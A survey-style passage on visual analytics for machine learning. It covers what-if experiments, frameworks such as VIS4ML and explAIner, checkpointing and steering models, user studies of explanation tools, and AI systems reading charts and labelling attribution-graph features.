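When a user filters the table by savings, the approval rates are 80% and 20%, but the filter compares different people, who also have different incomes, so the gap doesn't show that savings affect the model's decision. If the user instead adds savings to a rejected applicant's record, the model still rejects the applicant, however large the amount. This edit is a causal experiment on the model because it changes savings while keeping income fixed.

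Each experiment tests only the change the user made. If the model also approved anyone with savings above 50,000, adding 10,000 to an empty account would have no effect, and the user might wrongly conclude that savings never matter. A change can also produce a record unlike any real person's, which raises the same problem as the grey patches in occlusion tests.

Andrienko, Andrienko and colleagues (2022) object in *Visual Analytics for Human-Centered Machine Learning* that tools for trying different inputs and parameters "do not explain the internal logic of the models". A list of answers is not an explanation, but experiments can rule explanations out. A person who believed that any amount of savings improved the result from the lender's model would give up the idea after adding savings to one record and seeing no improvement.

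In published tools, what-if analysis is less common than changing the model. *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Chatzimparmpas, 2025) reports that 87 of 542 visualization techniques (16%) support what-if hypotheses, while 164 (30%) support refining or steering a model.

### How visual analytics added models to the pipeline

Visual analytics made models a separate part of the account of how people analyse data. Keim, Andrienko and colleagues (2008) argued in *Visual Analytics* that information visualization had concentrated on producing views and ways of interacting with them, and had done little to let users adjust the underlying calculations through those interactions. They therefore added analysis to Shneiderman's advice: "Analyze first, Show the Important, Zoom, filter and analyze further, Details on demand."

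One of their examples starts from satellite-navigation records of people's journeys. There were too many records to read in a single plot, so a database query picked out the stops and a clustering algorithm grouped them into frequently visited places. Charts of the hours and weekdays of the stops then helped an analyst work out what each place was for.

A 2009 encyclopedia entry by Keim, Mansmann and colleagues, also called *Visual Analytics*, draws the general process as four linked parts: data, visualizations, models and knowledge. The analyst can visualize the data directly or use them to build a model. The analyst can then use a visualization of the data to find a better model, or a visualization of the model to find its faults before changing its parameters or choosing another algorithm. The analyst uses what they learn in the next round. VisMaster's *The Visual Analytics Process* adds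 that an analyst who starts with an automatic method should inspect its model visually, and one who starts with a visualization should confirm the resulting hypotheses by automatic analysis.

*Knowledge Generation Model for Visual Analytics* (Sacha, Stoffel and colleagues, 2014) extended this diagram to cover the analyst's reasoning, which it describes as three loops.

- In the exploration loop, the analyst acts on the tool and notices findings. A finding might be that one place has stops only on weekdays between nine and five.
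- In the verification loop, the analyst interprets the finding and gains an insight, such as that the place is probably an office. This suggests a hypothesis to check, for instance that the stops will cease on public holidays.
- In the knowledge generation loop, the analyst comes to trust the accumulated insights, treats them as knowledge, and uses them to form new hypotheses.

The absence of an expected pattern also counts as a finding. Analysts may work on several loops at once, and they often answer one question while looking for something else.

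Sacha and colleagues also name the actions that analysts take in the exploration loop. "Manipulation" changes the visible area or highlights part of a picture, "model usage" applies a model, and "model building" creates one. These roughly match the three kinds of action in explanation tools, but the purpose is different. In the accounts by Sacha and colleagues and by Keim and colleagues, the model usually helps people understand the data. Keim and colleagues label this part of their diagram "models about the data".

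If the clustering algorithm divides the stops at one large café into two places, someone studying journeys will treat this as an error and adjust a setting. Someone studying the algorithm will want to know why it made the split, and changing the setting would remove the evidence. The first person can check whether there is really one café, while the second has to run the algorithm on other arrangements of stops.

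The 2014 account allows for pictures of a model, such as a display of the weights in a logistic regression, a simple classifier. Its loops also fit explanation tools well. In the Activation Atlas's baseball experiment, the resemblance to a shark's gums was a finding, the predicted mistake was a hypothesis, and pasting in the ball was the action that tested it. But the loops don't distinguish evidence the analyst found in existing data from evidence produced by an experiment.

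### Where people take part: the VIS4ML ontology

*VIS4ML* (Sacha, Kraus and colleagues, 2018) covers tools for building or improving a model. It presents an ontology, a machine-readable map of concepts and the relations between them. The ontology contains processes and their inputs and outputs, which can be data, models or human knowledge. The four classes of process differ in whether knowledge is an input, an output or both.

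| Class | Knowledge from people goes in | Knowledge for people comes out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | No | No | Updating a network's weights during training |
| Knowledge-driven | Yes | No | Starting a training session |
| Knowledge-oriented | No | Yes | Making a prediction for someone to read |
| Knowledge-centred | Yes | Yes | Exploring data visually |

The classes of process are separate from the steps of the work, which are preparing the data, preparing for learning, learning, and evaluating the model. Any step can contain several classes, and the developer may return to an earlier step after evaluation.

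In the ontology, whether a process changed the model is clear from its outputs but not from its class alone. Zooming around a chart and editing a decision tree can both be knowledge-centred, because the user contributes a decision and learns from the result, but only the edit has a new model among its outputs.

To find out what visualization was for, Sacha and colleagues examined 21 published workflows and found six goals. Most workflows had several.

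| Goal | Workflows, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Examine or prepare data | 8 |
| Examine or understand the model | 16 |
| Analyse input features or parameters | 10 |
| Follow the learning process | 10 |
| Analyse the quality of results | 16 |
| Compare models | 10 |

They then checked the ontology by tracing workflows through it, and added parts where a path was missing. The goals had come from these same workflows, so the good fit is not evidence that the ontology would cover new tools equally well. It is more useful as a checklist for developers, who can trace their own workflow through it and look for steps where other people found a visualization helpful.

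### Model states and transitions in explAIner

Spinner, Schlegel and colleagues (2019), in *explAiner*, made changes to the model an explicit part of their framework. A transition function takes a model from one model state, or configuration of its weights and parameters, to another:

f: MS_x → MS_y.

This f acts on whole models, whereas the f in earlier formulas turned one input into an output. In the small unit above, f changes the constant from −1 in MS₁ to −0.5 in MS₂. Retraining a network also moves it to a new state, but changing its architecture, such as by adding layers, produces a different model with its own set of possible states.

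The framework's basic component is the explainer, which takes one or more model states and produces either an explanation or a transition function. LIME, for example, takes one state and explains a prediction. Another explainer could propose a change that leads to a second state, and a third could compare the two. Eight other functions support this sequence, such as monitoring the model's accuracy, watching for shifts in the data, and tracking provenance (the history of the analysis).

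The researchers built part of this as an extension to TensorBoard, with separate screens for understanding, diagnosis, refinement and reporting. Refinement is the least complete. The software gives written recommendations based on rules of thumb, and the developer has to change the code and retrain the model.

In one example, a network misread a handwritten 7, and the user examined the image with two attribution methods. The software suggested adding convolutional layers, which look for the same small patterns all over an image. With these layers, the network recognised the 7, and the heat maps from both methods highlighted the relevant parts of the digit. By the framework's own definition, though, this was a move to a different model rather than a transition between states. The old network's units have no counterparts in the new one, so a tool can compare the two networks' outputs but not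 their individual units.

The user can save any result as a card in a bar that stays visible on every screen, add notes, and later arrange the cards into a report. Spinner and colleagues could have recorded the whole process automatically but chose to let users pick the important findings. This selection keeps the history short enough to read, but it can hide failures. If a developer tries 20 changes and saves a card only for the one that worked, a colleague who reads the report can't tell how much luck was involved.

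SOMFlow, one of the tools in the VIS4ML study, clusters time series by training models one after another. A history graph shows the models that led to the current one, and the user can go back to any of them and continue in another direction.

Nine people tried explAIner in sessions of about an hour. Two were new to neural networks, two analysed linguistic data but had no deep learning experience, and five developed models. They thought aloud as they worked with a simple and a complex network for recognising handwritten digits. A member of the research team sat with them to explain the software and guide them between tasks.

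All nine participants were positive about the tool's overall value, and all liked the provenance bar. Many would have merged understanding with diagnosis, and many criticised the diagram of the network. Several didn't trust the explainers' output. Some wanted the tool to do much more to help with refinement, while others doubted that any software could give good enough advice on it.

The study gathered opinions and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether explAIner helped people find more faults than they would have found without it. Having a researcher in the room probably made the tool easier to use and may have made participants more polite. Digit recognition is also a small, familiar problem, and some participants worried about whether the tool would work with larger models.

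### Watching a model train

During training, the model changes whether or not the user does anything. A tool that spends ten seconds calculating a heat map may display it after the weights have changed. In 2008, Keim and colleagues described the general conflict between interactive displays, which should respond within a tenth of a second, and analyses, which can take hours.

The usual solution is to save a copy of the weights at one moment, called a snapshot or checkpoint, so that the tool can explain a fixed state while training continues. Sacha and colleagues describe a doctoral student whose network for reading handwriting made too many errors. He captured snapshots for misread characters and drew them as heat maps, which led him to change how he scaled the images and set up the network.

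Snapshots take up a lot of space. A network with 10 million weights, at four bytes each, needs 40 megabytes per snapshot, so 1,000 snapshots need 40 gigabytes. Storing the activations of a single 512-unit layer for 10,000 photographs adds another 20 megabytes per snapshot. A developer can store only the weights and rerun the model when someone asks a question, but then the user has to wait.

Spinner and colleagues save space by summarising the network's numbers as they record them, which works because they know in advance which summaries their explainers need. However, this limits the questions a user can ask later. Suppose a tool records only the minimum, maximum and average of four weights. The sets (−1, 0, 0, 1) and (−1, −1, 1, 1) then look identical, although half of the first set is zero. Unless the tool also saved the weights, a user would have to repeat the training run to recover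 the difference.

Two checkpoints with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. If each classifies 90 of 100 test photographs correctly, they might fail on the same ten, or the later one might have corrected all ten earlier mistakes and made ten new ones. A line chart of accuracy is flat in both cases, so a tool has to keep the model's answer for each photograph to show the difference. If the tool draws a separate t-SNE plot for each checkpoint, the dots may also move because of t-SNE's random choices rather than anything the model learned.

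Most tools in the VIS4ML study that dealt with learning only monitored it. One exception let people help build a decision tree. An automatic method chooses, at each step, the input feature that best separates the training examples. This tool showed the developer the same calculations but left the choice to them, so they could reject a feature they knew to be unreliable. This is practical for a tree, which grows one question at a time, but less so for a neural network, which may go through millions of small updates. Chatzimparmpas examined 18 surveys of the field and found that 11 listed interactive, real-time training as a future challenge.

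### Comparing and steering language models

Comparing states is harder with language models because they usually generate each token partly at random. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a user who edits a model and sees a new answer can't assume that the edit caused it. A tool can account for this by comparing the two versions' probabilities for the next token, or by collecting many answers from each version.

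Comparing the internals avoids the randomness but doesn't show whether a difference affects the output. Attention Flows, for example, shows where two transformers' attention differs, but testing whether a difference has any effect requires a further experiment.

Steering changes a language model's behavior by altering its activations while it runs. Users of *circuit-tracer* can do this with the features in an attribution graph. Replacing Texas features with California ones made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento" without changing its weights, and the next ordinary run would have used the original features. In explAIner's terms, the model stayed in the same state. The prompt didn't change either, so a record of the model state and the input isn't enough to explain the new answer. A tool also has to save which features the user changed, by how much and at which tokens.

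If a developer left the California features switched on for every prompt, the result would in practice be a different model. The original model's test scores would no longer apply, even on subjects unrelated to American states. The developer also couldn't rely on adding up the separate effects of several edits to predict their combined effect, which Ma and colleagues found much less accurate for steering than for removing features.

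### Does the old pipeline already cover this?

Defenders of the classical pipeline can reply that it has always let users alter every stage. FilmFinder's sliders changed the table, and a menu could change the mapping. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note in *A Survey of Visual Analytic Pipelines* (2016) that users of Chi's data state model can choose new parameters and rerun a stage when they are unhappy with the result. Heer and Shneiderman list 12 kinds of interaction for visual analysis in general in *Interactive Dynamics for Visual Analysis* (2012). These include deriving new values or models from the source data and recording the history of the analysis, so neither is unique to explanation tools.

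A what-if tool could also be seen as a filter on a table too large to store. A fixed model defines an output for every possible input, so one could imagine a table with a row for each input. Running the model on an altered record would then amount to looking up another row, much as moving a slider reveals another film.

This accounts for where the numbers come from, but not for why the user chose those two rows. In the lending example, the comparison is informative because the two records differ only in savings. The pipeline cannot represent that one row is an altered copy of another, or which values the user held fixed. A designer can add columns for this information, and the usual charts will then display it, but the pipeline itself does not include the idea of an experiment.

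Editing the model is a harder case because it replaces every affected row of the imaginary table. The classical pipeline treats the source as given. If a FilmFinder user changed a film's running time from 90 minutes to 150, the chart would be wrong about the film. When a developer moves a threshold in a decision tree, the charts from before and after the edit can both be correct, each for its own version of the tree. Spreadsheets and scientific simulations also let people change the source and watch the results, so the problem is not unique to machine learning. In all these cases, a tool needs to label each chart with the version of the source it describes and mark saved results as out of date when the source changes.

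## Do these tools help their readers understand a model?

A tool can label every chart correctly and still not help its readers understand the model, so researchers have to study people using it. "Help" can mean at least four things: readers may like the tool, or they may use it to predict the model's behaviour, find a real fault in the model, or improve the model.

| Outcome | A study that can establish it | The comparison it needs |
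|---|---|---|
| Liking the tool | Users fill in a questionnaire or give an interview | Ratings of another tool by similar people |
| Predicting the model's behaviour | Users guess what the model will do in new cases, and researchers run the model to check | Guesses by people who didn't see the display |
| Finding a real fault | Users search a model in which researchers have planted faults | The same search without the tool, and some sound models to count false alarms |
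| Improving the model | Users change the model, and researchers test it on fresh data | Changes that similar people make in the same time without the tool |

Researchers often test a tool without comparing the results with what people could do without it. A developer who spends an afternoon with a tool and raises a model's accuracy from 90% to 93% might have done as well with a spreadsheet in the same time. A tool that succeeds on one measure can also fail on another. Readers can enjoy a heat map that has nothing to do with what the network learned, and they can correctly diagnose a fault without knowing how to fix it.

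### What 52 papers measured

More than a third of the techniques in the 2023 survey of trust had no user evaluation. In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) examined papers that did have some evaluation and compared their claims with their evidence. They narrowed 414 papers to 76 and sampled 52 of these. Each paper presented an interactive visualization and explained how users could change some part of a model or its development. The sample included ActiVis, BaobabView, DeepVID, the What-If Tool and the TensorFlow Graph Visualizer.

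In about three-quarters of the papers, researchers consulted experts to find out what the tool should do, but many of these papers didn't explain how the experts were chosen or what they knew. Half of the papers involved machine learning experts, but only five also involved experts in the subject of the data, even though many of the tools required both kinds of knowledge. These early studies involved 2 to 20 people, and in three papers the experts were the authors themselves. Several teams later asked the same experts to evaluate the finished tool. People who helped to specify a tool are likely to find it useful, so their approval is weak evidence that anyone else would.

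The papers also relied on familiar data. Nine used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, seven used CIFAR-10's small pictures, and six used MNIST's handwritten digits. A well-known data set is a reasonable first test, because a tool that misses a known pattern has clearly failed. But researchers who already know the patterns may build a tool that shows little else. One paper acknowledged that MNIST was too simple to teach users much about diagnosing a model.

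In 27 of the 52 papers, someone acted on what the tool showed, for example by correcting labels in the training data or removing a layer. An expert did so in 15 of these papers, and only the authors did in the other 12. Another 15 papers described an action that someone could take, and 10 described none. Only 19 papers described or quantified the effect of an action, usually as a change in accuracy or error. The other 33 gave no concrete evidence that the tool had affected a model.

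Even a measured improvement may show only that the tool helped once. Subramonyam and Hullman distinguish this kind of existence proof from evidence that a tool helps on average, which requires more cases and a baseline. The difference is large if the authors chose their examples after seeing the results. Only one paper in the sample reported that its authors had explored many possible analyses before choosing which to present.

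Subramonyam and Hullman take seriously the defence that much of this research is exploratory. In a design study, researchers build a tool for a particular group's problem and report what they learned. Demanding a large controlled experiment for every prototype would be premature, especially when few people have the expertise to take part. This justifies the small studies, but not the general conclusions that the papers often drew from them about the value of human knowledge in machine learning. Subramonyam and Hullman ask for better reporting instead of bigger experiments. For example, papers should report how long users took to learn the tool, where they got confused, how much work it took to find the published examples, and how the model performed before and after each change.

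The review itself also has limits. The researchers practised coding together on five papers, but each then coded about half of the sample alone. The review covers no papers from after 2022.

### Data scientists and planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether displays help people find faults. They watched 11 data scientists each use one of two popular tools on a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input feature, so a set of curves can show exactly how it works. The other five used SHAP's estimates of Shapley values for a different model, built from many decision trees.

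The researchers prepared six problems based on interviews with other data scientists. For one problem, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a program might when it fills in missing values. The model's predictions then jumped at age 38. Four of the 11 participants noticed that something was wrong. One of the others wrote of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

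On average, participants found about two and a half of the six problems, although the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a find. Two of the problems hardly depended on the displays. Ten people doubted that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, and eight realised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model. The other four problems were in the data, and participants found them only 11 times out of a possible 44. They still rated their understanding of the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

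The study shows that people can use a display confidently and still miss faults that are visible in it. No participants searched for the same problems without a tool, so the study can't show whether the displays helped a little, had no effect or made people less careful.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw normal displays, and the rest saw displays in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The second group had less confidence in the model but were about as likely to call it ready for use, and few people in either group mentioned any suspicions. Overall, about two-thirds rated the model as ready. One person who had seen the rearranged names wrote that the charts helped to "infer reasonable things about the model". More experienced participants were less easily misled.

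People who used the additive model read the displays more accurately and with less effort than those who used SHAP. Better chart design may not be the only reason, because the two groups were given different models. The additive model's curves describe it exactly, while SHAP summarises a more complicated model.

### Predicting what excites a unit

Experiments on feature visualization measure directly how well people predict a network's behavior, because researchers can check every guess by running the network. In the best-known study, by Borowski and colleagues, people predicted a unit's activation more accurately from photographs than from synthetic images (92% against 82%). The two experiments had only 10 and 23 participants, but each participant made many guesses. People with experience of neural networks did no better than people without it. Units that experts had picked for their clear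 visualizations were only slightly easier to predict than random ones, and the difference could have been chance.

The task was also designed to be easy, with one photograph in each question that activated the unit very strongly and another that hardly activated it at all. Participants usually had nine examples of each extreme to study. Their accuracy fell to 65% when they saw only one synthetic image, compared with 73% when they saw only one photograph.

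There is a good argument that this task understates the value of synthetic images. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs alone may not show which of the two a unit responds to. If a synthetic image contains only what the unit responds to, as it should, it should help people predict how the unit's response changes when someone covers the eyes.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether feature visualizations help people understand what activates a unit in a network. For each question, the 323 participants, recruited online, saw two copies of a photograph with a square covering a different part of each, and chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. As reference images, different groups saw synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs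 blurred everywhere except the most important patch. A control group saw no reference images.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, mixed sets or blurred photographs | 66–67% |

Participants who saw the synthetic images were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 60% for the control group, so the images added about 7 percentage points. Photographs added about as much. A study without a control group could have compared the 67% with the 50% expected from random guessing and credited the synthetic images with 17 points. The control group probably did better than chance because covering the main object in a picture usually matters more than covering a patch of sky. Two of the researchers, who knew the task well, did no better than the participants when they tried it, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation for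 the small gain.

Later experiments used similar tasks. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that people were no better at predicting how units would behave in networks that were bigger, had more training data or used newer designs. As the paper notes, all these tests assume that each unit represents something on its own, which superposition makes doubtful.

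In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), 174 people predicted how covering part of a photograph would affect three networks. Their success depended on both the network and the type of visualization they saw. One group saw no visualization, and the difference could be between that group and the others, so this result doesn't show that the newest method beat the older one. *VITAL* (2025) also asked people to predict the effect of covering part of an image. Such predictions have therefore become a standard way to compare feature visualizations, but they are still unusual for other kinds of model tool.

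### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies have better comparisons than the papers in Subramonyam and Hullman's review, but still measure people's opinions. *NeuroViz* (2026) presents a tool that animates a network's calculations during training. Its user study compared the tool with six others on usability, perceived mental effort and perceived trust. These ratings can show which tool people prefer, but not whether it helps them understand training better. The trust ratings are also hard to interpret, because people ought to distrust a tool that misleads them.

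For *FaCT* (2025), 38 people rated how interpretable an image model's learned concepts were. They saw the ten photographs that activated each concept most strongly, either with or without the relevant parts highlighted. Nobody saw both versions of the same concept, so memory of one version couldn't affect the rating of the other. These ratings measure only how clear a concept looks, so two people could both rate a concept as perfectly clear even if one thought it was "wheels" and the other thought it was "cars".

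*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for searching the features of sparse autoencoders. A user types a concept, picks a layer of the language model, browses a map of related features, and then tests a feature by entering new text or by strengthening the feature while the model writes. Twelve computer science students received 20 minutes of training, then spent 20 minutes using the tool to look for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a concept of their choice.

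The average answer to all ten questions was above 4 on a five-point scale. The highest score, 4.67, was for the overall workflow and for willingness to use the tool again. Participants also made specific criticisms, for instance that the map didn't separate relevant features from irrelevant ones clearly enough. The study collected ratings and comments but didn't compare ConceptViz with another tool, so it shows only that these students liked it, much as explAIner's study showed that its nine participants liked explAIner. The search for negative emotions could have tested accuracy if the researchers had fixed a correct answer in advance and timed a second group using an ordinary list of features.

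*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), a randomised experiment, shows why opinions can't be used as a measure of the other outcomes. Eighty people wrote instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. About half then saw a circular chart of how strongly the chatbot was likely to express traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. The program calculated these scores from the language model's activations at the end of the instructions. The others saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone could talk to the chatbot for ten minutes and revise their instructions.

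People who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. But they were no more confident than the control group that they could predict unintended behaviour, and they revised their instructions about as often (1.64 versions against 1.58). The two groups' final chatbots had similar scores on every trait. Building a supportive chatbot may have been too easy, and ten minutes too short, for the chart to make a difference.

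Trust was the only measure that differed. At the end, people who had seen the chart trusted their chatbot more, averaging 5.60 against 5.13 for the other group. But they had also reported slightly more trust before seeing the chart, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups, which weakens the evidence that the chart raised trust. If the effect is real, it isn't clearly a benefit, because trust rose without any measurable gain in control over the chatbot.

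The experiment also asked people to predict the chatbot's traits, and they misjudged 11 of the 15 that the researchers could analyse. They made these predictions before anyone saw the chart, so the result suggests that people need help but can't show that the chart provides it. "Misjudged" here means that their predictions disagreed with the program's scores, which were more reliable for some traits than others. When the researchers tested the scores on instructions written to express a trait at five levels, the levels explained 73–90% of the variation in the scores for traits such as empathy and formality, but only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

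These studies leave the earlier conclusions largely unchanged. People like the tools, and some displays help them make slightly better predictions. There is much less evidence that a display helps people find faults they would otherwise miss, or that it improves models on average.

### When the reader is an AI system

The classical pipeline ends with a person looking at a screen, and its advice about which visual channels work best is based on what people can see. AI systems can now also read charts. They read a model's features too, and write descriptions that people may read instead of the original evidence.

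In *Does visualization help AI understand data?*, Li, Sun and Wattenberg (2025) asked GPT 4.1 and Claude 3.5 to describe small artificial data sets. Some contained two to five clusters, some followed a curve that rose and then fell, and some followed a straight line with one outlier. The models received the numbers alone, the correct scatterplot alone, or the numbers with a correct plot, a wrong plot or a blank image. Each task had 100 data sets at each of four difficulty levels, for a total of 12,000 trials.

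The correct plot helped both models, especially on harder data. When there were four or five clusters, GPT 4.1 counted them correctly at least 2.3 times as often with the correct plot as without it, and Claude 3.5 at least 1.7 times as often. A blank image brought no such improvement, so the benefit came from what the plot showed.

A scatterplot contains only information that is already in the numbers. By Wu and Chang's test, a reader with enough computing power could count the clusters from either. The plot must have made the answer easier to reach, which is also the main reason people draw one. Adding the numbers to the plot sometimes even made performance worse. At one level of difficulty, Claude 3.5 recognised the curve 3.7 times as often from the plot alone as from the plot and numbers together.

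Wrong plots did the most harm. In the cluster task, the wrong plot showed a single cloud of points, and the models' responses mentioned the mismatch with the numbers in only 7 of 800 trials. An AI system given both a chart and its data may therefore not check one against the other.

The data sets had at most 120 points, and both models are now old and could not use advanced tools. An AI system that can write and run programs could apply a clustering algorithm to the numbers instead of looking at them, but its results would then depend on the algorithm's assumptions about what a cluster is. The experiment suggests that the form in which an AI system receives data can matter, as it does for people.

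### Labels written by language models

Labeling and grouping the features in one attribution graph can take a researcher an hour or two, so the task suits AI readers. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) automated it in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* for 5 to 60 cents a graph. A language model first describes each feature, using five text passages that activate it and the words it promotes or suppresses. The model then sorts the descriptions into named groups, without seeing where the features are in the network or how they are linked.

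To test the groups, the researchers gave a language model the description of one group and ten text passages, five of which activated a feature in that group. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the model picked the right passages 82% of the time for both the human-made groups and the automatic ones. It was right 55% of the time for random groups, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

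In a second test, the language model had to pick out the feature that belonged to a given group from a list of ten feature descriptions. It scored 83% on groups the automatic method made from the 100 most influential features in each graph, and 67% on groups made by people. This comparison favours the automatic method because that method groups features by their written descriptions. A person may group two features because they do the same job in one particular prompt, even if their descriptions have little in common.

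The method found a group for the intermediate place, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, so the group affected the model. But the researchers knew what they were looking for in this test. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to describe the steps earlier research had found.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) score labels for groups of a network's units by using them to make predictions. One language model writes a label after seeing which words in the prompts influenced the group. A second sees only the label and the prompts, and predicts how much each word influenced the group. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the calculated values, so a perfect label would score 1. The system labels and scores the group's effect on possible next words in the same way, and a third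 language model combines the two labels into a summary for people to read.

For questions about state capitals, human and automatic labels were about equally good at predicting influences on the groups, with average scores of 0.779 and 0.774. The automatic labels were better at predicting effects on the output, scoring 0.812 against 0.648 for the human labels. Part of that lead may arise because Arora and colleagues have the system write several candidate labels and keep the one that scores highest on this same test. Some individual labels did much worse than the average. For the group that promotes "Austin", the automatic label scored 0.437 for influences, and the human label scored 0.665.

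Labels can seem accurate even for a network with random weights, so *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) tests them by changing the model. Its method first measures how active each feature is on a few related prompts, then names the feature using fixed rules. One feature in the Dallas graph was most active on the word "is" and looked like a detector for that word. On the other prompts it was active on "is", "the" and "as", but always just before "capital", so the method labelled it as promoting "capital".

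The researchers tested whether the model would name Austin as the capital when they suppressed the groups for one state and strengthened those for Texas. This worked for 40 of 49 states with automatic groups, 38 with human groups for Texas, and none with random features. The human condition still used automatic groups for the other state, because people had annotated only the Dallas graph. The result shows that the automatic groups for Texas were about as useful as the human ones.

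Results varied by topic. Using the same kind of test, always with automatic groups, Birardi and Paulo redirected 73% of answers about state capitals and 78% about which author created a character, but only 42% about company founders and 19% about painters. These figures are best cases, because the researchers tried several combinations of groups for each pair and searched for the strength that worked. Random features with the same advantages never exceeded 8%, so the labels do carry information about the model, but a good result on capitals doesn't imply a good result on painters.

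Some parts of a model may have no good short label. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe the signals that made attention heads attend where they did, then tested whether each description fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random ones. The descriptions passed this test for 63% of the signals in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. If a tool labeled every link in Gemma's graph without qualification, most of the labels would therefore be untested guesses. It would be better to leave those links blank or mark them as unexplained.

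### When a picture still helps

An AI system that can run the model and query its data does not need a chart to answer an exact question. If someone asks how many of the ten dogs in the earlier example the program missed, the AI system can count them and reply "five".

Pictures are more useful before anyone has an exact question, which was also the best argument for projections. AI systems can do part of the search for something worth asking about. Patel and colleagues automatically annotated graphs for 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, had a language model rate how interesting they were, and read the top ten themselves. Two seemed worth reporting. In one, the model being studied continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features about rivers were active although the passage didn't mention water. It later added "of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead.

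Reading a graph takes an hour or more, so nobody would have read all 1,000. But the top ten can't show how many interesting graphs the language model missed. A person would need to read a random sample of the other 990 to estimate that.

A picture can also help someone check what an AI system has told them. Suppose an AI system examines the cat and dog program and reports that the program misses small dogs. As evidence, it shows the five missed dogs, four of which are small. If four of the five dogs that the program recognised are also small, size doesn't explain the misses. A reader could see this in seconds from a display of all ten photographs in two rows, missed and recognised, but not from the AI system's selection.

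ConceptViz has a similar display for feature labels. It plots text passages by how strongly they activate a feature and how closely they match the feature's automatically generated label. Passages that activate the feature but don't match the label appear in one corner. In one example, the label was "references to plants and plant-related topics", and a passage in that corner used "plant" to mean a factory. The feature was partly responding to the word itself, which the label didn't mention. A person could find this without reading every passage because the display put the likely counterexamples in one place.

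A person checking an AI system's account needs evidence that the system didn't select. This includes the cases that count against the account as well as those that support it, the exact model and inputs, and the query or program that produced each number. An ordinary program should draw the charts directly from the data, because an AI system that has misunderstood the data may repeat the mistake in its charts.

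The person also needs to see the account tested with a prediction that could fail. Before anyone runs the program on 20 new photographs of small and large dogs, the AI system should state which ones the program will miss. The person can check the answers without knowing anything about neural networks. For attribution graphs, the equivalent test is an intervention, such as swapping one state for another. Software can repeat this test thousands of times, and people can then examine the cases where the prediction was wrong.
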